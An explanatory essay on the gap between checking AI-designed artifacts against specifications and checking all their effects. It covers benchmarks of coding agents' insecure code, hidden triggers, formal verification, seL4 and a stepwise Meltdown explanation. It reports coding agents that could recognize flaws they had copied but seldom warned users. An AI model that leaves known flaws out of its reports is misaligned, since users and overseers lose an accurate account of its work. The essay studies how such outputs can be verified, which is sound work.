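# Checking an AI-designed artifact against its specification versus checking all its effects

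## What a specification covers and what it leaves out

Engineers usually judge an artifact by comparing it with its specification, a written statement of what it must do. An artifact that passes probably does its job, but it may also do something unwanted that the specification doesn't mention. Checking for that is a separate task and usually a much harder one.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) mentions a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a crafted archive write outside the import folder. An archive, such as a zip file, holds a set of files and their names, and the importer uses each name to decide where in the import folder to put the file. On most computers, two dots in a file's name mean "go up one folder". If the importer doesn't check the names, a file with enough of those dots in its name is written elsewhere on the disk, perhaps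 over a program that the computer will later run. Ordinary archives contain no such names, so every test with an ordinary archive passes. Snyk, the security company that made the flaw public, reported in *Zip Slip Vulnerability* (2018) that it affected thousands of projects, including some from HP, Amazon and Apache. Presumably most of that software had passed its tests.

### Terms

An *artifact* is a designed thing that people use, such as a program, chip, molecule or machine. Its *specification* is the written statement of what it must do and sometimes what it must not do. A *specification check* tests or proves that the artifact meets its specification. A *full-effect check* would establish that the artifact has no harmful effects in use, including effects the specification doesn't mention.

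Effects that the specification leaves out can be accidental or deliberate. A *side effect* is one that nobody intended, like the importer's stray file. A *concealed function* is one that a person or system built in and hid from the people who check the artifact. Its *trigger* is the rare input or condition that activates it. A concealed function can be harmless. Irvine's *Security*, an article on the limits of testing, describes a popular spreadsheet in which the developers had hidden a flight simulator.

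*Testing for Software Security* (Thompson and Whittaker, 2002) draws two overlapping circles, one for everything the software should do and one for everything it actually does. The part of the first circle outside the overlap contains required behavior that the software gets wrong or omits. Conventional testing is good at finding these faults because the tester has a document to work from. The part of the second circle outside the overlap contains anything the software does beyond what is required. In the paper's example, a media player plays every format flawlessly but does so by writing the film or song to unencrypted temporary storage, where anyone can copy it, and a tester who checks only the picture and sound will pass it.

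### Listed cases and all cases

The two kinds of check differ in their quantifiers, the logician's word for phrases such as "for every" and "for some":

- Specification check: for every listed input and every listed observation, the result agrees with the specification.
- Full-effect check: for every possible input, every possible observation and every setting of use, nothing harmful happens.

The most familiar omission is untested inputs. For example, a tester might try an archive importer on forty archives, none of them hostile. A mathematical proof can cover every input, under certain assumptions, but only for the properties that someone chose to state.

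Observations are easier to overlook. Suppose one of the forty archives contained a name full of dots. The test could still pass if the tester only compares the imported documents with the originals, because the stray file sits in a folder that the tester never opens. Thompson and Whittaker therefore advise testers to monitor side effects too, such as file writes, changes to system settings and unexpected network traffic. Such monitoring would expose the side effects of both the importer and the media player, but testers could still miss any effect that isn't on their list of things to observe.

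A specification may also leave out the settings in which a program is used. On a laptop, under an account with few rights, the stray file may be a nuisance. On a server where the importer runs with full rights, the same file can give an attacker control of the machine, even though the importer and the archive have not changed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) similarly says of ordinary failures that a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment, and that engineers then had no method for using reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another.

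A specification can contain prohibitions. Once someone adds the sentence "the importer writes nothing outside its folder", a specification check covers the stray file, and a tester can look for it. But somebody has to think of the prohibition first. Irvine describes ordinary requirements as statements of what a system will do, whereas people concerned with security want assurance about what it will not do. "Will not do anything harmful" is a claim about an unlimited number of things. Testing can refute it with one bad archive but can't establish it with any number of good ones. The claim also provides no criterion for passing, so whoever runs the check must recognize a harm that no document describes.

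### Testing as sampling

Even when the list of observations is complete, there are usually too many inputs to try them all. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1969) calculated how long it would take to test a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. The only thing to observe is the product, and the correct answer is never in dispute. But there are 2<sup>54</sup> pairs of numbers, about 18 thousand trillion, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. Hardware that does a billion multiplications a second would finish the same job in about seven months, but it would need more than 10<sup>22</sup> years for pairs of 64-bit numbers, the usual size now.

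When there are too many cases to test them all, the remaining option is what Dijkstra called "testing by sampling", which means trying a feasible number of cases and inferring something about the rest. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness requires looking inside the mechanism. A sample does support a statement about failure rates, though, and a simple rule provides one when no failures have occurred.

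Suppose an artifact fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the largest *p* that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set this probability equal to 5% and solve:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

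After *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*, and the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded.

For *n* = 3,000, the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in a thousand. If the true rate were one in a thousand, 3,000 trials would all be clean about 5% of the time. If it were one in ten thousand, they would all be clean about 74% of the time, so a test of this size would usually miss the fault. At that rate, if a million people each used the product once, there would be about a hundred failures.

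Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. None of the published series examined contained a major blood vessel injury that cost the patient life or limb. The upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. These bounds are worst cases compatible with the data, not estimates of the actual risk. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5*n*) as a single best estimate, which gives one in 7,500 for 3,000 trials with no events.

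The rule has conditions, and for unlisted effects they matter more than the arithmetic. First, the trials must resemble real use. Three thousand archives from honest customers bound the failure rate for honest customers, but not for an attacker, who can choose an archive that causes a failure. Second, the tester must have named the event and looked for it in every trial, because the rule applies only to "the event about which we are concerned", as the statistician James Hanley put it in a passage Eypasch quotes. If the tester compared only the contents of documents, 3,000 clean imports bound the rate of garbled documents but not the rate of stray files.

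### Where sampling runs out

Some failures are so grave that even a rate of one in a million is far too high. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even for a critical system that fails at that rate, they put the chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about one in ten.

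Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing before the aircraft flies. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no prior opinion, who has watched a system run for some period without failure, should give even odds that it will run for the same period again. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require watching a billion failure-free hours first, or about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, 95% confidence takes three times as long. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, uses a stricter target of one chance in a billion of failure over a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for one failure is then 1.14 million years with a single copy of the system, 114,155 years with ten copies running side by side, and 114 years with 10,000. One failure gives very poor statistics, so a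 respectable test needs about three, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Some systems can be tested much faster than they operate. Butler and Finelli show that if a system receives only one input a month, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test shrinks to 16 days. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way saves no time. Faster computers have helped more generally. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation, but judge that their basic message still holds. There is still doubt about whether the simulation is accurate and whether each result is correctly judged.

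Failures this rare also occur in practice. In data on some large software systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Yet scheduled air travel is remarkably safe, as Strigini (2025) pointed out at a workshop. The figures limit what anyone can demonstrate in advance by running a system and watching it, but they do not show that the system is dangerous. Part of engineers' confidence comes from other sources, chiefly from keeping each new design close to an older one with a long record. This source of confidence weakens as designs become more novel.

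Sampling works even less well against a concealed function. Suppose a program misbehaves only when its input contains one particular 64-bit string, the length of eight characters. There are 2<sup>64</sup> such strings, about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, so a tester who tries a trillion at random has about a 5 in 100 million chance of hitting the trigger. At a million tests a second, a trillion tests take under twelve days, but reaching a 50% chance of finding the trigger would take about 400,000 years.

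The rule of three still holds here, but it is misleading because it covers only random inputs. After a trillion clean tests, the tester can truthfully report a failure rate below 3 in a trillion for such inputs, but the person who planted the trigger knows which input to send and can trigger the failure every time. Irvine gives a more extreme example, in which a login program grants full control of the machine when given one particular eight-character name followed by one particular eight-character password. There are some 10<sup>38</sup> possible combinations, and a billion machines, each running ten million tests a second, would need about 10<sup>14</sup> years to try them all. The code responsible is in the sound card driver, not the login program, and reads the keyboard from there.

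This matters for AI risk because an advanced AI might offer designs that people could not have produced themselves and that are unlike anything with a long track record. In a 2022 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people cannot tell by inspecting such a system's output whether its consequences will be good, and that any output they could fully check would be too weak to prevent a catastrophe. The strength of this argument depends partly on how people have found, or missed, effects of existing artifacts that the specifications did not list.

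The first cases are about software: programs by AI agents that pass their tests but are still insecure, programs with machine-checked proofs, and programs written to deceive a reader. The hardware cases that follow are chips with a hidden circuit, diesel vehicles that behaved differently on the road than in the official test, and circuits that work in ways their designers could not explain. The last cases are drugs that act on the wrong molecule and new substances with harms that nobody had listed.

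## AI-written programs that pass their tests and stay insecure

People increasingly hand programming to *coding agents*, AI models that read a project's files, write code and run it without step-by-step help. In "vibe coding", the user says what the software should do, tries it out and rarely reads the code. Trying it out is a specification check, often an informal one, and the agent settles every question the user did not raise. Wu and colleagues built the Last Secure Code Benchmark to measure how often the resulting code works but has a gap like the document importer's.

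### How the benchmark separates the two checks

The benchmark starts from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 come from public records, and security experts rebuilt the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java software. For each vulnerability, the researchers had a vulnerable program and a corrected version. They removed the code around the flaw and asked an agent to rewrite it from a specification. Each vulnerability gives three tasks, for a total of 450: filling in the missing function, writing the whole missing file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The median length of the removed code ranges from 94 lines for the function tasks to 2,480 lines for the largest tasks.

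The specifications describe what the code must do and never mention security. Two sets of hidden tests grade the result, on average about eleven for function and seven for security. The security tests attack the running program and check for the attack's effect. Before using any test, the researchers ran it on the vulnerable and corrected versions of the original program. Both versions had to pass the functional tests, while the vulnerable version had to fail the security tests and the corrected one had to pass them. Reviewers also rewrote any clause of a specification that held for only one version. So neither the specification nor the functional tests favor the safe program, and an agent that secures its code does so without prompting from either.

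The researchers had to write most of these tests from scratch. Many of the security tests in their source data searched the program's code for signs of the fix, so an agent could have passed by putting the right words in a comment, which the computer ignores. The new tests check the program's behavior instead. As a control, they pasted each fix into the vulnerable program as comments and confirmed that the security tests still failed.

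### Results

Wu and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and four Chinese models. Each model tried every task once, without network access.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
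| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Claude Fable 5 produced 410 working programs, and 297 of them were open to the attack. A user who accepted each program once it worked would have had no warning about any of the 297. The tests were hidden from the agents, so this is a different problem from models gaming their tests.

A model that secured one version of a task often failed to secure another. Claude Fable 5 secured at least one of the three versions for 57 vulnerabilities but all three for only 18. Three of the Chinese models took about twice as many steps as Claude Fable 5 but secured fewer tasks. Different models secured different tasks, and at least one of the six succeeded on 198 of the 450, leaving 252 that no model secured.

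### An importer with 33 checks of its own

One task involves a service that exports a program's settings as a zip archive and imports them again. The settings are in YAML, a plain-text format in which an entry can carry a tag that names a type of object. The default parser in the library available to the agents creates whatever object the tag names, and some of those objects write files or contact other computers. Anyone who can upload an archive can therefore make the server do either, even if every file name in the archive is harmless.

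The specification requires the importer to parse each entry as YAML and leaves the choice of parser open. Kimi-K3 chose the default parser. It then wrote 27 checks and, while running them, found that the importer reported success on a corrupt archive despite importing nothing. It fixed that error and extended its checks to 33. All of them passed, as did the 14 hidden functional tests.

The four hidden security tests uploaded archives with hostile tags. Three created a file on the server and the fourth made the server send a request to another machine, so the program failed all four tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the same library's safe parser, which rejects such tags, and passed both sets of tests. The two parsers give the same result for ordinary settings, so more checks with ordinary settings would not have exposed the difference. Kimi-K3's checks covered ordinary and damaged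 input, but not malicious input.

### Policies that nobody stated

The agents did best on memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it should use. A machine-checked proof can sometimes guarantee this property. Across all six models, 34.3% of attempts at these tasks were both functional and secure. The rates were lowest for *server-side request forgery*, in which an outsider gets a server to fetch something it should not (2.4%, or three of 126 attempts), and *information exposure*, in which a program reveals data it should withhold (0.7%, or one of 144). These two groups are small, with seven and eight vulnerabilities respectively.

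Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by where the defense comes from. Agents, like careful programmers, include some protections routinely. One memory-safety task involved a loop that follows references from one image to another in an image file. The specification did not cover images with no references. Five of the six models wrote a loop that handles an empty list, which is ordinary good practice, and all five passed the security tests. GPT-5.6-Sol omitted the check, and its program crashed on every malformed file.

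Other protections depend on a policy about how people will use the program. In an information-exposure task, the agents had to write a nine-line definition of some settings, including a password, for syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. All six models labeled the password like the neighboring settings, so syft printed it with the rest of its configuration, including in the component lists that its users publish. GLM-5.3's attempt passed all 11 functional tests but failed five of six security tests. The fix changes two labels. Claude Fable 5 ran the rebuilt program, saw that these settings appeared in the output and reported this as the intended behavior. In the records of their work, none of the six agents mentions that the value is a password, although the field's name identifies it as one.

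The same gap appears in a request-forgery task, where agents had to write code for LocalAI, a program that serves AI models, to fetch a file from an address supplied by the user. The address could point to the server's own disk. The fix adds one check that the file is inside the models folder. No agent included it, and GPT-5.6-Sol's attempt passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 security tests. An attacker could read the server's password file. Nothing in the function indicates which files a stranger may read, because that depends on who will be able to send requests to the server.

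This explanation fits the two ends of the scale better than the middle. Agents avoided one kind of flaw, in which user input becomes part of a system command, in 34.7% of attempts, but they avoided a closely related kind, in which user input runs as program code, in only 4.9%. Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference. Memory probably matters too. Their experts who examined 120 failed attempts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw. Attempts that did so provide little evidence of whether the model could have worked out the policy itself.

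The researchers also reran four of the models with an extra sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". GPT-5.6-Sol rose by 21.5 percentage points to 46.2%, and its functional score hardly changed. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max reached about 38%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point. Evidently several of the models already knew many of the defenses but had not applied them. The added sentence is a general prohibition, so the agent still has to work out what counts as harm, and the gains came mostly for standard kinds of harm. For the three models that improved, about half of the attempts at tasks involving memory safety, file handling and the importer's type of flaw were now secure. Information exposure and request forgery stayed near the bottom.

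### How far the figures generalize

The 25.1% comes from tasks built around real vulnerabilities, so it doesn't measure the share of agents' everyday code that is secure. For the public cases, the researchers also favored large projects and fixes that touched many lines. The original programmers would score zero on these tasks, because every task is based on a mistake in their code. The benchmark therefore can't show whether agents are more or less careful than people.

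Its security tests look for one known flaw in each task. Programs that pass may have others, so even they are far from having been checked for all their effects. The results may also understate Claude Fable 5's performance, because it lost some attempts when Anthropic's content filters blocked them.

Eight of the 15 authors list an affiliation with Alibaba's Qwen team, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and specifications. This could have favored Qwen3.8-Max, but it came third on both measures, and the broad result is similar for all six models. The lack of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, is a bigger limitation of the evidence.

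*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) later reported a far higher rate. Claude Sonnet 5.5, working as an agent on 48 tasks, produced code that was functional and secure in 86.7% of attempts. Asking for secure code raised this only to 87.9%, because more programs were secure but fewer worked. Both the model and the tasks differ from those of Wu and colleagues, so the two papers can't show how much of the difference is progress. I expect the choice of tasks accounts for a good deal of it.

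Data from real projects are also less alarming. Kraishan (*Not All Agents Are Equal*, 2026) searched 8,933 proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share projects, for patterns that often signal a security problem. These patterns appeared in 2.9% of changes by agents and 4.6% of changes by people. For instance, the agents' changes contained fewer passwords written directly into the code. The data end in July 2025, and people may have given the agents easier work. More importantly, a search for suspicious patterns finds only flaws visible in the text. It would probably have missed both the syft password, where the code looks like the harmless code around it, and the missing check in LocalAI.

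### Flaws copied from nearby code

The agents in the syft task followed the example of the settings next to the password. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested how much such examples matter. They chose 20 places in C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred and where similar code existed elsewhere in the project. For each place, they prepared one copy of the project in which most of the similar code was safe and another in which most of it had the flaw. In both copies, the agent had to write the same missing code from the same short description.

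All five models succeeded less often in the copy with flawed examples, by 25 to 49 percentage points and 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts with safe examples and 42% with flawed ones. In one pair of tasks, it read the same neighboring file in both copies, and its code checked that a value stayed within bounds only in the copy where that file did. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were among the five, so the problem isn't confined to the models in the older benchmark.

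The researchers picked places where there was something to copy, and they counted an attempt as a success if the project compiled and one known malicious input did not crash it. The gap also combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones. A second experiment separates the two by having agents write new web services either alone or beside existing services that the new one did not need. Insecure existing services lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. So the effect is much smaller when the agent does not need to consult the existing code.

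Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. In the C and C++ projects, telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap for every model, and warning them not to copy bugs narrowed it. Gaps of 11 to 32 points remained with either that warning or a general request for security. In the web services, the warning reduced both the benefit of good examples and the harm from bad ones, so the agents seem to have copied less overall rather than more selectively.

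This complicates one reason engineers trust a new design, which is that it stays close to an older one with a long record. The new design also inherits the older one's faults, including those not yet discovered. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar cause for one of their results. GPT-5.6-Sol secured 20.0% of the tasks in which it filled in a single function but 30.7% of those in which it rebuilt a larger part of the project, where less of the original structure remained to imitate. The pattern did not hold for every model, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 22.7% to 16.0%.

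The agents could often recognize the flaws they had copied. Sun and colleagues asked three of the models whether the flawed code they had just written contained any bugs, and the models identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. Yet they had seldom mentioned it in their final reports to the user. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a warning in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The researchers questioned only agents whose code was flawed, so the 69.9% figure doesn't measure how often a model would report an imaginary bug in sound code. Still, a separate review takes little effort compared with the flaws it could catch, and the researchers recommend one.

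### Finding violations of rules that nobody wrote down

A reviewer who knows the relevant rule has an easier job than one who must work it out. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with *logic bugs*, which are violations of an implicit rule, or *invariant*, about how software should work. In software testing, an *oracle* is a means of recognizing a failure. A crash is a convenient oracle because it signals a fault in almost any program. Logic bugs rarely cause a crash or any other failure that automated tools detect. The program keeps running and gives a wrong answer, which a tool can't recognize as wrong without the rule.

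The researchers collected 21 past logic bugs from four widely used programs and libraries, nine of them from the database SQLite. They gave an AI model, Claude Mythos 5, the source code from before the correction and tried four methods. In code review, the model reads the code and tests its suspicions. In an informal proof, it tries to argue that the code is correct and looks for the point where the argument fails. *Fuzzing* runs the program on a great many generated inputs. *Symbolic execution* treats the inputs as unknowns and calculates which values would lead the program down each path. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the number of bugs that each method found, first when the model had to infer the rule and then when the researchers supplied it:

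| Method | Rule inferred | Rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The model found nearly all the bugs by reading and reasoning about the code when it was given the rule, but missed about half or more without it. The code and the model were the same both times, so most of the difficulty in the missed cases lay in knowing what the program should do. The two automated methods did badly even with the rule. In the symbolic execution trial, the model spotted 13 bugs by reading the code, but the tool could confirm only two.

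The 11 bugs that code review found without the rule show that an unwritten rule can still be discovered. Code contains a lot of evidence about its purpose, and newer models make better use of it. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

The scoring was somewhat generous. A model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs, and a bug counted as found if any input made the old and corrected programs behave differently. The researchers assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning, but some could have been lucky. The scoring also needs a corrected program for comparison, and nobody has one for a new program with unknown bugs.

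Policies about use are probably harder to infer than the rules in this test. Much of what SQLite should do is visible in its own code, whereas the need to hide syft's password depends on where users send the output. The study did not test rules of that kind, but its methods work on current software as well as on old bugs. Pogorelec reports that in a separate round of tests, the researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the hardware security project Caliptra, the Rust compiler and the Linux eBPF verifier. The compiler and the verifier are themselves checkers. The compiler rejects programs that break Rust's rules on memory, and the verifier decides whether a small program is safe to run inside the Linux kernel.

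## What machine-checked proofs add, and what they assume

Testing covers a sample of inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. In *formal verification*, engineers write a mathematical model of the machine, state a property the program should have, and prove that the program has that property whenever it runs on the modeled machine. A small program then checks each step of the proof. No general method can settle such questions for every program, so someone has to find each proof. For decades, this took experts years, but AI models can now do much of the work.

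### A proof about three lines of code

Suppose a bank uses this procedure to move *x* euros from account *a* to account *b*:

```
balance[a] := balance[a] − x
balance[b] := balance[b] + x
limit[a]   := 0
```

The third line, a leftover from an old experiment, cancels the payer's overdraft limit.

The model of the machine is a table with a balance, an overdraft limit and an owner for each account. The symbol := replaces one entry and leaves the others alone. The property relates the balances afterward, marked with a prime, to the balances before:

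balance′[*a*] = balance[*a*] − *x* and balance′[*b*] = balance[*b*] + *x*

To prove it, we call the starting balances *A* and *B*. After the first line, account *a* holds *A* − *x* and account *b* still holds *B*. After the second, *b* holds *B* + *x* and *a* still holds *A* − *x*. The third line changes no balance, so both equations seem to hold for every *A*, *B* and *x*.

A proof checker would reject this argument. If *a* and *b* are the same account, the first line changes the balance of *b* too, and the second line changes it back. The author has to add a *precondition* that the two accounts differ, and whoever calls the procedure must ensure that they do. Forcing the author to deal with such cases is one of the main practical benefits of writing proofs. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes the same benefit for the program that runs almost all Python code. One of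 its odd cases is an object that changes a dictionary while the dictionary is being searched for that object.

Proof tools such as Lean and Rocq check proofs with a *kernel*, which accepts a step only if it follows from a fixed set of logical rules. This checking is mechanical, even though finding a proof may take great ingenuity. As Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025), it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense along the way, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Nobody needs to trust the model or read its proof, but somebody needs to read the property being proved and the description of the machine.

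The bank's model simplifies by letting numbers grow without limit. Most computers store a whole number in 64 bits, and a sum beyond the largest value that fits typically wraps around, so a payment into a large enough account could make its balance negative. The proof would still be valid for the model, but not for the bank's actual computers.

### Proving that nothing else changes

With the precondition added, the proof goes through, and the procedure still cancels people's overdraft limits. The property mentions two balances and nothing else. A *frame condition* is a clause in a specification about what must stay the same. Here it could read:

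- For every account *c* other than *a* and *b*, balance′[*c*] = balance[*c*].
- For every account *c*, limit′[*c*] = limit[*c*] and owner′[*c*] = owner[*c*].

Now the proof fails. The second clause requires limit′[*a*] = limit[*a*], but the third line sets the limit to zero, so any payer with a limit of 500 euros is a counterexample. Without that line, the proof succeeds. The author could also write the whole condition as "no entry in the table changes except balance[*a*] and balance[*b*]", which covers overdraft limits even if nobody thought of them.

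A bank with 50 procedures and 40 kinds of entry could need up to 2,000 such clauses, and adding one new kind of entry would mean revising all 50 procedures. *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) adapts a solution from artificial intelligence research, where people had struggled to tell a reasoning program what an action leaves unchanged. For each kind of entry, the specification's author writes one statement of what could explain a change in it. For instance, an overdraft limit changes only when a clerk runs the procedure for setting limits. The checker can then derive that a payment leaves the limit unchanged. Forty statements replace up to 2,000 clauses, and writing them reminds the author of effects that the specification omitted.

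A frame condition, which requires that nothing changes beyond what the specification allows, makes part of the full-effect check provable. For example, a proof can establish that the document importer changes no file outside its folder, whatever archive it receives. But the proof covers only what is in the formal model of the system. If the model includes the disk but not the network, the importer could send the documents to a stranger without violating the condition.

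### Proving that nothing leaks

Frame conditions limit what a program changes. A program that changes only what it should can still leak secrets, because its permitted output may depend on private data. Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) defines a property that rules this out, *noninterference*. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see.

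Suppose Alice, whose work is secret, shares a printer with Bob. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from the two of them, and let *w* ∖ Alice be the same sequence with all of Alice's commands deleted. Noninterference requires that, for every *w*:

what Bob sees after *w* = what Bob sees after *w* ∖ Alice

If the printer numbers all users' jobs in a single sequence, it fails this test. When Alice prints twice and then Bob prints once, Bob's receipt shows the number 3, but it shows 1 if Alice's commands are deleted. Bob can work out how much Alice prints, although she never sent him anything. Giving each user a separate counter prevents this leak.

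The definition of noninterference doesn't name particular routes by which a secret might escape, such as counters, so nobody has to list them. A proof of noninterference also covers a revealing error message, a full disk and a locked file, if the model includes them. For this one kind of harm, such a proof comes much closer to checking all effects than a list of prohibitions does.

In its pure form, the property is too strict for most programs. A login page has to tell a stranger whether a password is right, which reveals a little about the password. Designers must allow exceptions, and each exception is a policy decision. Somebody must also mark what is secret. A proof could have guaranteed that syft hid any setting marked as secret, but it couldn't have added the mark that the AI models left off the password.

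The definition also depends on what counts as something Bob sees. If the model includes his receipts but not how long he waits for them, a delay caused by Alice's printing doesn't count as a leak.

### seL4 and the processor beneath it

That last gap affects seL4, the best-known verified software. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and decides which other programs may communicate. (The kernel of a proof tool is unrelated.) In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave only as an abstract specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe memory operation. The proof took about 20 person-years.

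Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, added a proof that seL4 enforces a form of noninterference. If an administrator configures seL4 to keep two programs apart, neither can learn about the other through any route in the model. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and some hand-written machine instructions were correct. Other researchers later checked the compiler's output, but they still assumed that the hardware was correct.

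Murray and colleagues also stated that their proof didn't cover *timing channels*, in which one program learns about another from how long something takes. A common source is the processor's *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. If two programs share a cache, each can slow the other's next read by pushing out its data, and the proof's model included the data but not these delays.

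In January 2018, researchers disclosed two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, that turned such delays into a practical way to steal data. Both exploit the processor's habit of running instructions ahead of time, before it knows whether it should. Meltdown, as Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) described it in a paper of that name, works roughly like this:

1. The attacker's program tries to read a byte of the kernel's memory. The processor will refuse, but it runs the next few instructions with the secret byte before the refusal takes effect.
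2. Those instructions read one of 256 places in the attacker's own memory, one for each possible value of the byte. The processor copies the contents of that place into the cache.
3. The processor registers the violation and cancels the results.
4. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places. The fast one is in the cache, and its position reveals the byte.

After step 3, every register and memory location holds the value that the processor's manual prescribes, so a frame condition over registers and memory would hold. The only trace is in the cache, which the manual treats as a performance feature. Spectre works differently, by causing another program to speculatively execute instructions that use that program's own secrets, but it leaves the same kind of trace.

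Neither flaw refuted the seL4 proofs, which are theorems about a processor without such traces, so checking the proofs again wouldn't have revealed the flaws. People found them by experimenting with real chips, and the seL4 developers then added defenses for affected Intel processors. Once an effect is known, engineers can include it in a model. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) describes a working version of seL4 that divides or clears the processor's shared caches when it switches between protected programs. This works only if engineers know every place in the processor where one program can leave a trace for another.

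Ordinary assumptions can fail too. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. The bugs came from violated assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. One system's proof, for instance, assumed that no message would arrive twice, but the system sent messages by a method that can deliver duplicates. They found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered, although protocol errors are a common source of serious bugs in unverified systems. They then built tools to test the assumptions, and these tools automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Proof and testing worked well together here because the proofs narrowed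 down where the testers needed to look.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Few projects could commit 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The company worked with Theorem, a verification start-up. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

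The researchers took their properties from existing tests. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Programmers had already written one or more entry points for each library, small programs that pass a string of bytes to the library's functions. A fuzzer looks for an input that crashes such a program. The researchers instead stated that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Claude then wrote a proof, and Rocq's kernel checked it. The project covers 239 entry points in this way.

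The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can test only a negligible fraction of them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. People won't read proofs that long, and they don't need to if the checker is sound.

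According to OpenNET, the attempt also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of reserved memory) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. OSS-Fuzz had tested these libraries heavily, so this is good evidence that proof finds bugs that sampling misses. Some proofs therefore apply to a repaired version of a library, and anyone still running the old version has the old bugs.

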